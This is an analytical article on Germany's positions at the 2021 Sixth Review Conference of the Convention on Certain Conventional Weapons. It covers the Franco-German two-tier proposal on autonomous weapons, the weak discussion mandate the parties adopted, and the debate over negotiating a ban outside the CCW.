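# Germany at the 2021 Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the failed mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons

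## What Germany wanted before the conference, 2016 to 8 December 2021

Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014 governments have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. In December 2021 the parties to the CCW met for their Sixth Review Conference, a meeting they hold about every five years to review the treaty and set future work. Human Rights Watch (2021) described their choice as either opening negotiations on a protocol or negotiating outside the CCW, but they did neither.

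Germany had helped run the talks from the beginning. Its governing parties promised in 2018, and again in 2021, to work for an international ban on weapons beyond human control. Germany also wanted the rules to be agreed in the CCW, where a single objection can block them.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework of general provisions. Its protocols contain the bans and restrictions on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2021 the convention had 125 High Contracting Parties, the treaty's term for states that have joined it.

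A new protocol begins with a negotiating mandate, a decision by the parties that instructs a body to negotiate the protocol's text. A conference of the parties then adopts the protocol. It binds only the states that consent to it, and takes effect six months after the twentieth state consents.

The parties decide by consensus at every stage up to adoption, which in CCW practice means that a text passes if no party objects. Each party can therefore veto the mandate, a paragraph of the draft or the finished text. A state that dislikes a protocol could stay out of it, but the veto also lets it stop all the others from adopting the protocol under the CCW.

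A discussion mandate is much weaker than a negotiating mandate, because it only authorises a body to consider options. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has handled autonomous weapons since 2017, started with a discussion mandate. Its task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", as Bruun quotes it in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, an account for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In 2019 the parties added the job of considering, clarifying and possibly developing the "normative and operational framework", meaning the rules and practices that apply to these weapons. Neither version of the mandate included writing a treaty. The GGE is open to all parties and also works by consensus, so even a recommendation needs the agreement of every delegation.

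### Germany as chair and as France's partner

The German government's annual disarmament report to parliament, *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2021* (2022), records that Germany co-chaired the first informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and afterwards took the chair. A German ambassador, Michael Biontino, presided over the 2016 informal meeting, which drew up the mandate for the GGE. The Fifth Review Conference adopted the mandate that December. Germany thus helped create the GGE and set its modest initial terms, and five years later it regretted the group's failure.

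Germany's coalition agreement of 2018 called for the worldwide proscription of autonomous weapons "devoid of human control". At the GGE in Geneva that same year, however, Germany joined France in proposing a political declaration, a text that states endorse without taking on legal duties. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), attributed the gap to conflicting pressures. The German public was uneasy about military matters, while the government wanted to keep its options open in artificial intelligence and to hold a common line with France, which would not support a full ban. Frank Sauer, a specialist who attended the talks with a campaigning group, thought the declaration a good first step but worried that some states would sign up to it in order to prevent any further steps.

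In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies in full to these systems. They also keep responsibility for the use of force with humans and name the CCW as an appropriate forum. Germany backed and promoted the principles. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, some 40 members of the Alliance for Multilateralism, a grouping that Germany and France led, took up the principles and called on states to help develop a framework from them. In the foreword to the Bundesregierung's *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2020* (2021), Foreign Minister Heiko Maas listed "killer robots" among the technologies that were testing older arms control instruments.

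### The two-tier approach

Germany's most detailed proposal before the conference is a three-page paper it wrote with France, *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021). The two governments proposed to rule out fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones, which is why diplomats speak of a two-tier approach. The exact definitions are in a companion paper, France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021). Germany supported the French definition, according to *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler, 2022), a policy brief from the Berlin institute SWP.

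In the French definition, a fully autonomous system can act "without any form of human supervision or dependence on a command chain" by setting its own objectives, or by changing its initial programme or the framework of its mission without human validation. A partially autonomous system can make decisions in "critical functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement", but only within a framework of action that a military command has assigned. France excluded remotely piloted weapons, "automated" systems, non-lethal systems, and autonomy in minor functions such as holding altitude from the scheme.

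France and Germany wanted each party to commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use first-tier systems, and to take the national measures needed to keep that commitment. France reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon could give no lasting assurance of compliance with humanitarian law and would contradict the guiding principles on human responsibility and accountability.

The second tier takes up most of the joint paper. Its general requirement is "appropriate/sufficient human control" over the whole life of the system, and the two governments spelled out what that would involve at each stage:

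- During development, the state tests and certifies the weapon for reliability and predictability, and reviews whether it is lawful.
- Before deployment, a human command defines or validates the mission: the objective, the type of target, and the limits in space and time.
- During use, a human approves any substantial change to those parameters. Operators keep communication links and can switch the system off, "unless technically not feasible".
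- After an attack, the state can reconstruct what the system did, investigates credible allegations of violations and prosecutes those suspected of grave breaches.

Commanders and operators would also have to understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. These are real demands, but the exception for technical feasibility is wide. A submarine drone that cannot receive signals might qualify, even though an off switch would matter a good deal on such a weapon.

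France and Germany also proposed a committee of technical experts inside the CCW, which they had first suggested in 2017. The committee would follow developments in the technology and let states voluntarily exchange good practice on legal reviews. It would have no power to inspect weapons, and each state would apply the controls itself at national level.

#### An air-defence battery as a test

The crew of a battery that protects a military camp from rockets might choose a sector of sky, set the hours of operation, restrict the targets to objects on a ballistic path towards the camp, and switch the system to automatic. From then on, the radar detects a rocket, the software classifies it and the launcher fires within seconds, without anyone pressing a button. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count this battery as an autonomous weapon, because the ICRC's definition covers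 any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

Under the Franco-German scheme, the battery is not fully autonomous. It did not choose its objective, it cannot redraw its sector, and it remains under a crew with a commander. It looks like a partially autonomous system, because France lists interception and engagement among the critical functions. But France also excluded "automated" systems without explaining how to tell them from partially autonomous ones, so a government could argue that the rules don't cover the battery. If it does count as partially autonomous, it would probably comply with the rules, because the crew has fixed the target type, the area and the time, and can turn it off.

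The battery would fall into the forbidden tier only if it operated outside its crew's supervision and, for example, added passing aircraft to its list of targets without human instruction. No armed force has an obvious reason to want that. Moyes (2021), of the British campaigning organisation Article 36, centred his criticism on this point in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*. He argued that merely activating a weapon already places it in some framework of command, so a ban on weapons outside any such framework constrains almost nothing. He wanted the test to be whether a commander can understand the system, rely on it and confine it closely enough in space and time to foresee its effects. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, likewise observed that weapons autonomous in the full French sense do not yet exist.

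Site36's *A UN convention on lethal autonomous weapons systems is not in sight*, a German blog post of December 2021, describes a harder case than the battery. A soldier orders a drone to check the faces of the people in a vehicle and then destroy it. Marius Pletsch, of a German peace organisation, regarded this as a fully automatic attack, because after giving the order the soldier can only call it off. Under the French definition it is partially autonomous, and lawful if the state meets the conditions for control. The ban on fully autonomous weapons that Germany was offering would therefore not cover a drone that picks out people by their faces, and the two-tier approach relies almost entirely on its second tier.

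The GGE's chair in 2021, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, included the distinction between full and partial autonomy in his working paper, but several delegations questioned whether regulation could be based on degrees of autonomy. Bruun found that opinion was moving towards a different two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and regulate the rest according to how forces use them. The two-tier structure that France and Germany favoured therefore gained support in 2021, but not their proposal to separate the tiers by full and partial autonomy.

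#### Treaty or declaration?

The two papers leave the legal form open. France and Germany wrote of a "normative framework" that the parties would adopt under the CCW, with a preamble and an "operative" part. That layout suits a treaty and a political declaration equally well. They asked for "commitments" and "agreement", but did not request or rule out a protocol or a legally binding instrument.

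After the August session, Moyes confidently placed France and Germany among the states that rejected a legal response "at this stage" and sought a political outcome, perhaps as early as the Review Conference. He was campaigning for a treaty and had reason to be suspicious, but his reading agrees with what the two countries had proposed in 2018. Bruun's lists suggest that Germany's position was slightly more cautious than France's. She names France among the states that warned, in varying degrees, against premature regulation, but she names Germany neither there nor among the supporters of a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch reported that most CCW parties called for such an instrument at the September and October session, so Germany's silence on the point set it apart from the majority.

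One reason may be that the German government had not decided what it wanted. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues noted in July 2022 that Germany, unlike France, still had no national position on autonomous weapons, and suggested that differences between the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry might explain it.

### A new coalition

After Germany's parliamentary election in September 2021, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats agreed to govern together. In their coalition agreement, they rejected "lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely removed from the disposal of humans", in Site36's translation, and promised to promote the outlawing of such weapons internationally.

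The word "completely" confines the promise to roughly the same class of weapons as the first tier of the Franco-German proposal, and excludes the air-defence battery and the face-checking drone. The parties did not name a forum or say whether outlawing meant a treaty. The promise was less than the Greens had asked for in opposition, when they criticised Germany's preference for non-binding rules and called for a treaty ban, outside the CCW if necessary.

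The new government, with the Green politician Annalena Baerbock as foreign minister, took office on 8 December 2021. That day in Geneva, the GGE was finishing its last session before the Review Conference. The German delegation had presumably spent nearly all of that session under the outgoing government's instructions.

### The session of 2 to 8 December

The GGE met for twenty days in 2021, more than in any earlier year, and had to agree in the final five on its recommendations to the Review Conference. Pecsteen had circulated a draft report on 22 November. According to Acheson (2021), who reported from the session in *Good faith and ambition need apply*, he proposed two steps: a political declaration to record what the group had already agreed, and the start of negotiations on an instrument. The second step would have turned the GGE into a negotiating body in 2022. Pecsteen did not specify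 that the instrument should be legally binding, and he encouraged delegations to accept some "constructive ambiguity". A state that wanted a treaty and a state that wanted a declaration could both have accepted his wording, and in principle it suited Germany well.

India, Turkey and the United States considered the declaration premature and too far-reaching. The United States also disliked the word "instrument" because it seemed to favour a binding text. Russia opposed the chair's plan for a new mandate outright and wanted the group to continue under its 2019 mandate.

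Accounts differ on which states did the blocking. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), a statement from the main campaign for a treaty, names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. A later SIPRI account singles out India and Cuba among the delegations that opposed most of the draft. Cuba's inclusion is surprising because Bruun counts it among the supporters of a binding instrument. Both accounts name India, and Bruun also lists it among the objectors, but she singles out Russia, whose opposition many delegations considered a significant obstacle.

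On 8 December the substantive passages, including the proposed mandate, were removed from the report. Pecsteen reissued the passages meant for the declaration as a chairperson's summary, which carries less weight because it commits no state. One of the few remaining paragraphs recorded that the group had considered various proposals and that "no consensus was reached".

The record shows little of Germany's own part in the session beyond its presence. The speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) show that Germany spoke on each of the five days, but they don't give the content. According to the meeting log in the UN Office at Geneva's *2021 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2021), Germany spoke for 72 seconds on the afternoon of 3 December, while a single Russian intervention lasted more than seventeen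 minutes. Bruun attributes positions in that session to many delegations but none to Germany alone. Germany's reaction to the result is clearer. On 17 December, the day the Review Conference settled on a further discussion mandate, Switzerland (2021) declared on behalf of sixteen states, including Germany, that the conclusion of the GGE's work had "disappointed us deeply".

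## What Germany said and what was decided in Geneva, 13 to 17 December 2021

The Sixth Review Conference opened on Monday 13 December at the Palais des Nations in Geneva, with the French ambassador Yann Hwang presiding. The GGE had ended its session five days earlier without recommending a mandate for its future work, so the conference had to write one itself. The existing mandate expired at the end of the year, and unless the parties agreed on a new one by Friday, the GGE would have none for 2022.

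That deadline favoured governments that were content without new rules on autonomous weapons, because those that hoped for rules needed the group to keep meeting.

Main Committee II dealt with autonomous weapons and the GGE's mandate, while Main Committee I dealt with the rest of the treaty, including mines and incendiary weapons. Germany spoke in the opening debate and in Main Committee II, and joined a closing statement on Friday.

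### The European position

Germany came with a position it shared with the 26 other EU governments, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the 6th Review Conference* (2021), which ministers approved on 15 November. The ministers wanted the GGE to continue "based on a solid mandate, to allow for progress". They called the CCW "the relevant international forum" and said they expected it to deliver results. They insisted that human beings must make the decisions on the use of lethal force, exert control over the weapons they use and remain accountable.

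The ministers did not call for a treaty on autonomous weapons or for negotiations. They cited the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as a reason to value the convention, not as a model for what to do next. "Solid" could describe a negotiating mandate or a slightly better discussion mandate. The vagueness is understandable, because Austria wanted a binding instrument, France had warned against premature regulation, and both had to accept the text.

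The ministers were much firmer on the convention itself. They wanted "every effort" made to preserve its operational continuity and future, and they announced €1.6 million over two years to strengthen it. Ending the conference without a group would have been a serious defeat for governments with that priority.

An EU delegate spoke for almost nine minutes on Monday afternoon. Sweden (2021) told the conference that it fully subscribed to the EU's statement. No written text of that statement has been found, so the November conclusions are the best guide to the EU's common position. Germany itself may have wanted more or less than this joint position contains.

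### Two German speeches without a text

Germany began speaking at 16:11 on Monday and spoke for six minutes and forty seconds, according to the log in the United Nations' *6th Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2021). Russia and the United States each spoke for one second less. Of the states that spoke that afternoon, only Chile and Peru spoke longer than Germany, so this was a full statement of position. But the debate covered the whole convention, and Germany may have spent much of its time on weapons other than autonomous ones.

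Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists Germany again on Tuesday 14 December, in Main Committee II, between Cuba and the Netherlands. The committee was there to decide the GGE's future, so this was the obvious time for Germany to ask for a negotiating mandate or argue for a weaker outcome.

No written text of either speech has been found, so what Germany said on Monday and Tuesday is unknown and cannot be inferred from its other positions.

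More is known about what others wanted from the conference in those two days. Campaigners handed Hwang a petition from more than 17,000 people calling for negotiations on new law (Acheson, 2021, *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*). New Zealand argued that the CCW could not be a forum that opens discussions on the most pressing weapons and then fails to conclude them. Human Rights Watch, in its *General statement convention conventional weapons sixth review conference* (2021), urged states not to "simply roll over the discussion mandate" with two weeks or less of meetings in 2022, which it considered wholly inadequate.

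### How the mandate shrank

The starting point was the November draft by Pecsteen, the GGE's chair. Under this draft, the group would have worked towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems", as quoted by Bruun. Whether or not it was binding, the instrument would at least have given the group a text to produce.

Main Committee II went through three drafts of its own, which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* dates to 14, 16 and 17 December. The wording of the mandate in the 14 December draft is not known. On 16 December, Austria mentioned the argument that the mandate had to be broadened to accommodate diverging views. This suggests that the 14 December version was narrower, but not that it provided for negotiations.

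Delegations worked on the text behind closed doors between the two drafts. Wednesday's public meetings were in Main Committee I, where an exchange over a different paragraph showed how hard it was to bargain with Russia. Panama proposed a sentence on the perspectives and participation of women, Russia offered a weaker version, and Panama accepted it. A few hours later, Russia called for the deletion of the whole paragraph, including its own wording (Acheson 2021, *Bracketing human suffering and gender diversity*). The final declaration still included the balanced involvement of women and men, according to Hertwig (2022) in the German journal *Vereinte Nationen*.

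The compromise sentence on autonomous weapons appeared on Thursday 16 December, and Acheson (2021) quotes it in full in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*. It left out Pecsteen's term "instrument" and directed the group to work on "possible measures" and "other options". Nearly all the delegations that spoke regretted the lack of ambition and said they would join a consensus only in a spirit of compromise.

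The main weakening had already happened by then. The mandate that the conference adopted on Friday, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), has almost the same central sentence as Thursday's draft. Under that draft, the group was to build on recommendations and conclusions "contained in the reports of" the GGE, while the final version refers only to the recommendations and conclusions of the GGE. The reason for the cut is unclear. Russia had objected during the week to mentions of Pecsteen's summary, and one guess is that some delegations feared a summary attached to a report would count as "contained in" it.

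### What the final sentence allows

The central instruction is to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Any party can therefore submit any text, including a draft treaty, and expect the group to discuss it. Eleven states did this in 2022 with a draft Protocol VI, but the group had no duty to do more than discuss it.

"Elaborate" is the strongest word in the mandate and goes further than the exploring and considering in the earlier mandates. To elaborate a measure is to work it out in detail, which could well include drafting. But the parties named no measure, and the word "possible" means the group could finish without elaborating any.

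The words "by consensus" add little in law, because another paragraph already requires the group to conduct all its work that way. Their position in the sentence still matters, because a delegation could cite them to argue that the group may not even begin to work out a measure that someone opposes. The mandate asked the group to elaborate possible measures, but the United Nations report for 2022 records only that it "considered proposals and discussed the elaboration" of them.

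The mandate comes closest to mentioning a treaty in the phrase "taking into account the example of existing protocols within the Convention". Those protocols are binding and range from a ban on blinding lasers to restrictions on incendiary weapons. A state that wanted a new protocol could now argue that its proposal fell within the mandate. But the group only has to take the example into account, so it could study how the laser ban came about and then write a voluntary manual.

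The sentence goes on to "other options related to the normative and operational framework". This covers nearly everything short of a protocol, including a political declaration, the code of conduct that the United States had been promoting in the GGE, a compendium of existing law, or nothing new at all. The options that delegations presented in 2022 included binding instruments, a non-binding instrument, and the view "that no further legal measures are needed". The mandate left room for the positions of both supporters and opponents of a treaty, which is presumably why they could all accept it.

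The rest of the sentence requires the GGE to build on its own recommendations and conclusions, such as the eleven guiding principles. The group never agreed on Pecsteen's summary of the 2021 talks, so it does not have to build on that. It may also bring in legal, military and technological expertise, which lets it hear experts without creating the committee of technical experts that France and Germany had proposed.

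An earlier paragraph of the mandate binds the group to the "agreed recommendations" of the 2016 informal meeting, so the modest terms Germany had helped write still applied alongside the new sentence.

Suppose Austria proposes a one-sentence ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Under a discussion mandate, the GGE may discuss the sentence and even refine it, but if Russia replies that existing law is enough, the group can only report at the end of the year that it considered a proposal. Under a negotiating mandate, Russia could still have blocked the finished protocol. But the delegations would have been meeting to agree a text, and Russia would have had to argue over clauses instead of over whether to write any.

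### Who objected, and to what

Russia entered the week wanting the GGE to continue under its 2019 mandate, and had argued in the group that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. In the committees, it opposed references to Pecsteen's summary, explosive weapons and cluster munitions. It did not get everything it wanted on the mandate, because the word "elaborate" and the reference to existing protocols both go beyond the 2019 terms.

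The United States, India and Russia were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to sources quoted in Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). The United States had previously pointed to possible benefits of autonomous weapons, such as precision. Hertwig also names Israel among the states that opposed regulation at the conference, but does not mention India.

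Public accounts of the week contain little about India's and Israel's positions beyond this general opposition. Both had raised more specific objections at the GGE sessions earlier in 2021, where India insisted that the legal review of weapons was a national matter and Israel opposed "human control" as the agreed standard. These objections conflicted with the Franco-German proposal, which relied on human control and legal reviews.

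On Thursday, delegations disagreed sharply over whether the compromise was worth having. Austria feared that such a broad mandate would lead to protracted discussion. Given the urgency, it found the argument that something is better than nothing "not very convincing on this issue". Palestine argued that postponement favours weapons developers by giving them time to work before any rules exist.

The United States responded to delegations that had asked whether multilateralism was eroding by denying that disappointment amounts to failure or that a lack of consensus amounts to erosion. It said the essence of multilateralism was to recognise differences but "stay committed to keep working until we can achieve consensus".

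The American answer is reasonable as a general account of diplomacy. Negotiators do need time, and the sixteen states that Germany joined the next day also accepted that views in the CCW converge slowly. But patience only helps if the states that object have some reason to change their position. Under the CCW's rules, a government satisfied with existing law gets what it wants for as long as the talks continue without result.

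Austria did not block the text, and its argument has a weakness too. Rejecting the mandate would have left the GGE without instructions, and would have brought a treaty nearer only if governments were ready to negotiate elsewhere.

### Ten days

On Friday 17 December the parties still had to settle how long the GGE would meet in 2022. According to Acheson's *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, Russia insisted on a maximum of ten days. The United States preferred twelve and gave reasons, which the Russian delegation called "artificial". Russia repeated that its position had not changed, and the conference settled on ten days, half the time the GGE had had in 2021.

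Acheson, who works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and is openly angry with Russia, reported that everyone in the discussion except Russia wanted more than ten days. But the same article says that Cuba supported Russia on this and the other disputed points, so Russia was probably not quite alone. States clearly did not divide over the number of days in the same way as they did over a treaty. The United States, for example, doubted the need for new law but sided with the majority on the number of days.

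Spain protested that if every delegation but one could agree to more days, consensus should mean following the room, and that it was hard to see why a minority could use consensus as a veto. Germany supported these remarks. Acheson does not give Germany's wording, but this is the only point in the week where an account of the debate attributes a position to Germany individually.

Germany's support for Spain was notable for a government so attached to the CCW. Spain was in effect asking for something close to majority rule, at least on procedure, and the parties had never understood consensus that way. Germany's support did not change the result. The conference scheduled the group for two weeks, 7 to 11 March and 25 to 29 July 2022, the amount of time Human Rights Watch had warned against.

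### The closing statement

On Friday, the Swiss ambassador, Felix Baumann, read out a joint statement, the fullest text Germany put its name to that week. Nine of the sixteen states behind it were EU members: Germany, Austria, Belgium, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. The others were Switzerland, Norway, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa and New Zealand.

After recording their disappointment with the GGE, the sixteen cited the guiding principles and significant progress on substance in 2021 as achievements of the talks. They regretted that the group had "failed to capitalise on" this progress. They also said a "key understanding" from the work so far was that autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law are "de facto outlawed and their use must be prevented".

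This dividing line depends on whether a weapon can be used lawfully, whereas the one Germany had drawn with France depended on the weapon's degree of autonomy. Germany could hold both views, since France also doubted that fully autonomous weapons would pass the legal test. But a ban on unlawful weapons adds little to existing law until states say which weapons they mean, and the sixteen conceded that there was not necessarily a consensus on "which autonomous weapons should be regulated and how".

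Speaking on behalf of the sixteen, Switzerland said the mandate "should have been clearer and more ambitious". They still welcomed the continuation of the GGE and promised to make every effort to achieve substantive progress. They warned that merely repeating earlier discussions would be inadequate to the task, and that technology could overtake the talks at their present pace.

The sixteen states said the consensus practice should not "be abused" and that states invoking it to protect their positions should do so "responsibly and seldom", once all other avenues are exhausted. They accepted that a state may block a decision, and their position was milder than the Spanish intervention that Germany had supported. Neither Spain nor France joined the sixteen's statement, though France may have stayed out because it held the presidency of the conference.

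Several of the sixteen states also spoke separately in the closing session. Austria said that the CCW "does not emerge stronger" from the conference. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said jointly that decisions should not be subject to a veto, and Ireland called blocking agreement a misuse of consensus. Reaching Critical Will's list of closing remarks includes no separate statement by Germany.

### Did Germany ask for a negotiating mandate?

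No known document shows that it did. "Clearer and more ambitious" could describe a negotiating mandate, and Austria or Mexico may have understood it that way. But the sixteen did not use the word "negotiate" or ask for a binding instrument. Switzerland, which spoke for them, had not supported one in the GGE either, though Bruun notes that it did not want a political declaration to be the final outcome. Both states that wanted a treaty and states that had not decided could support the phrase.

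Germany did not submit a proposal of its own to the conference. The four working papers that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for the week came from the Red Cross, China, the Holy See and Russia. *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress from the same month, lists France and Germany as sponsors of a legally non-binding declaration. That entry may reflect their proposal from earlier years, so it is weak evidence of what Germany wanted that week.

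Germany most likely pressed for a stronger mandate than the one it got, without asking for treaty negotiations. The new coalition had been in power for less than a week, and the European position it inherited called only for a "solid" mandate. The speeches of 13 and 14 December could still change this conclusion, especially given the coalition's promise on autonomous weapons.

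## How Germany explained the failure and the argument over leaving the CCW, December 2021 to 2022

Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock is not known to have commented on the Geneva result in the weeks after the conference. The government gave its explanation in the disarmament report for 2021, which the cabinet adopted on 27 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In a public summary, *Annual Disarmament Report for 2021 adopted by the Cabinet* (2022), the Foreign Office listed artificial intelligence in weapon systems among the new challenges for arms control but did not mention the conference.

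### The government's account

In the report's passage on autonomous weapons, the German government described the GGE's 2021 sessions as constructive at first. It said Germany had worked closely with France to explore a consensus, and that their two-tier proposal had entered the discussion. According to the report, the group then failed to give the Review Conference substantive recommendations because of "insbesondere russischer Blockade" (Russian obstruction in particular). The parties could agree only that the group should continue and intensify its work in 2022.

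Russia outright opposed the chair's plan for a new mandate. It had already blocked all CCW work under pandemic conditions until April 2021, according to Hertwig in Vereinte Nationen (2022). The German government was more lenient and attributed the 2020 standstill to the pandemic.

But the government blamed Russia only for what happened in the GGE. It did not say why the conference itself produced no negotiating mandate or which states had opposed one. The word "intensify" also fits poorly with a year in which the group would meet for ten days instead of twenty.

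The government also wrote that the eleven guiding principles of 2019 include politically binding statements on the need for sufficient human control. The relevant principle calls for "a responsible chain of human command and control" and does not specify how much control is enough. The United States and Israel resisted human control as a standard, so the German wording made the existing agreement look broader than it was.

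### Who else blocked?

Three days after the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing negotiations. Hertwig blamed Russia, the United States and Israel. Klare (2022) named Russia and the United States in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, an article for the American magazine Arms Control Today. The Japan Times began its report with Japan and the United States. In August 2022, Al-Dailami, Hunko and Nastić of the opposition Left party wrote in *Internationale Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme* of vetoes by the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom.

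The lists differ partly because they refer to different events. Russia did most to remove substance from the GGE's report and to shorten the 2022 sessions, whereas several states opposed a treaty. Decisions by consensus also leave no record of votes. A government can say in a closed meeting that it will object, and nobody then puts the proposal forward. "Veto" is therefore an imprecise word for what the United Kingdom or Japan did, and there is little evidence against Japan in particular.

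The United States appears in every list except the German government's. Germany depends on it for its defence. The United Kingdom is also a NATO ally, Japan is a fellow G7 member, and Israel is a close partner. In April 2022, when Germany and the United States were arming Ukraine together, the German government could criticise Russia without diplomatic risk, but criticising the United States would have been awkward. Whether this influenced the wording is a guess, and the phrase "in particular" does allow that other states were also responsible.

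What Germany should do next depends on which states opposed the mandate. If only Russia did, Germany and its allies could agree on rules without it. If the United States also objected, Germany would have to persuade its most important ally or join a treaty that this ally rejected. The second case fits the evidence better, because the United States had considered even a political declaration premature.

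During the conference, the British campaign group Article 36 published *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations*, which warned supporters of a treaty against a "blame game" that would make partnerships harder to build later. It also predicted, fairly accurately, that the conference would rescue the GGE with an unambitious mandate and that the survival of the talks might then look like a victory. The German government did not present the result as a victory, writing that the parties had "lediglich" (merely) agreed to carry on.

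### Reactions in Germany

German researchers had hoped for more. On 1 December, in *Internationale Beratungen über autonome Waffen gehen in die nächste Runde* (2021), a press release from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, Anja Dahlmann saw a chance for a stronger mandate that would let the parties "finally" begin negotiating a binding protocol in 2022. She wanted the protocol to require human control, and so to prohibit weapons and uses that lack it. A month earlier, researchers in AI and computer science had appealed to German party leaders to outlaw autonomous weapons and stop the arming of military drones. The appeal appeared in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021).

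Campaigners abroad thought the new coalition might help them. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* cited the German and Norwegian coalition agreements as promises to act, in the same passage where the campaign said a process outside the CCW was likely. That was optimistic, because the German promise did not specify a forum.

The 2021 coalition agreement also narrowed the promise by adding the words "lethal" and "completely" to the 2018 wording. Al-Dailami and colleagues asked the government why. They also asked whether Germany wanted a legally binding result, and why it was not among the 23 states that called in March 2022 for a ban on weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements.

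The government had already told parliament in June 2022 that it would continue "active efforts" to outlaw lethal autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control. Its September reply to the Left was less forthcoming. According to *Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*, by Al-Dailami, Nastić and colleagues, the government declined to comment on the coalition agreement because it was not an official government document. That is a poor reason, since the government had adopted the coalition's promise almost word for word in its disarmament report five months earlier.

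The Greens, who now ran the Foreign Office, had demanded more in opposition. *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020), a post on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, recounts that in early 2020 the Bundestag rejected three proposals from the Greens and the Left for a binding ban. The government the Greens later joined did not mention a forum outside the CCW in the 2022 report's passage on autonomous weapons.

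### The argument for leaving

The simplest argument for leaving the CCW is that it works by consensus, so any one of its 125 parties can block even a discussion. At the Review Conference, about twenty states wanted to review the protocol on incendiary weapons, and Ireland proposed informal consultations. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia and Cuba blocked the consultations. Ireland objected that consensus was giving "the power of veto to a small number of states", and Mexico said the convention was losing its substance and relevance.

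Governments that shared this frustration did not all want the same thing. Brazil, Chile and Mexico were the most explicit, and Klare writes that their joint closing statement raised the possibility of a path outside the CCW. Hertwig writes that Austria, Ireland and Mexico compared the situation to the cluster munitions talks and considered negotiating in parallel with the CCW. Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister called for new international law but did not quite call for leaving the CCW.

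Human Rights Watch proposed two ways to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Willing states could organise negotiations themselves, as they had for mines and cluster munitions, or the UN General Assembly could mandate them by majority vote, as it had for the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. Germany joined the mine and cluster munition treaties but stayed away from the nuclear talks and has not joined that treaty. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it either.

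The number of states that would take part is less clear than campaigners suggested. Stop Killer Robots counted 68 that wanted a legal instrument. Human Rights Watch listed 40 by name, including Egypt, which has signed but not ratified the CCW, and China, which wanted a ban only on use. Dozens more had endorsed the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement, so the claim of a majority depends on counting states that may not have endorsed it individually. Four EU members (Austria, Croatia, Malta and Spain) were on the list of 40, but Germany was not.

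Spain wants a treaty even though it is building the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a network of combat aircraft and drones, with Germany and France. Parts of the system will have autonomous functions. This complicates Völkerrechtsblog's 2020 argument that none of the states willing to commit themselves to a ban intended to develop autonomous weapons or could do so.

### What happened with mines and cluster munitions

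Both treaties came after disappointing results in the CCW. In May 1996 its parties tightened the protocol on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited willing governments to agree on a ban, and they signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. In November 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway then announced its own talks. Germany was among the 46 governments that endorsed the plan in Oslo in February 2007, and participants adopted the convention in Dublin in May 2008. Germany ratified the mine treaty in 1998 and the cluster munition treaty in 2009.

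The precedents clearly support leaving the CCW on grounds of speed. Each treaty took less than two years from the first invitation, while by December 2021 the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than seven years.

By 2022 the mine treaty had 164 parties and the cluster munition treaty had 110, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel had joined neither. Four of those five were among the states blamed for the 2021 result. The United Kingdom and Japan, which some accounts also blamed, had joined both.

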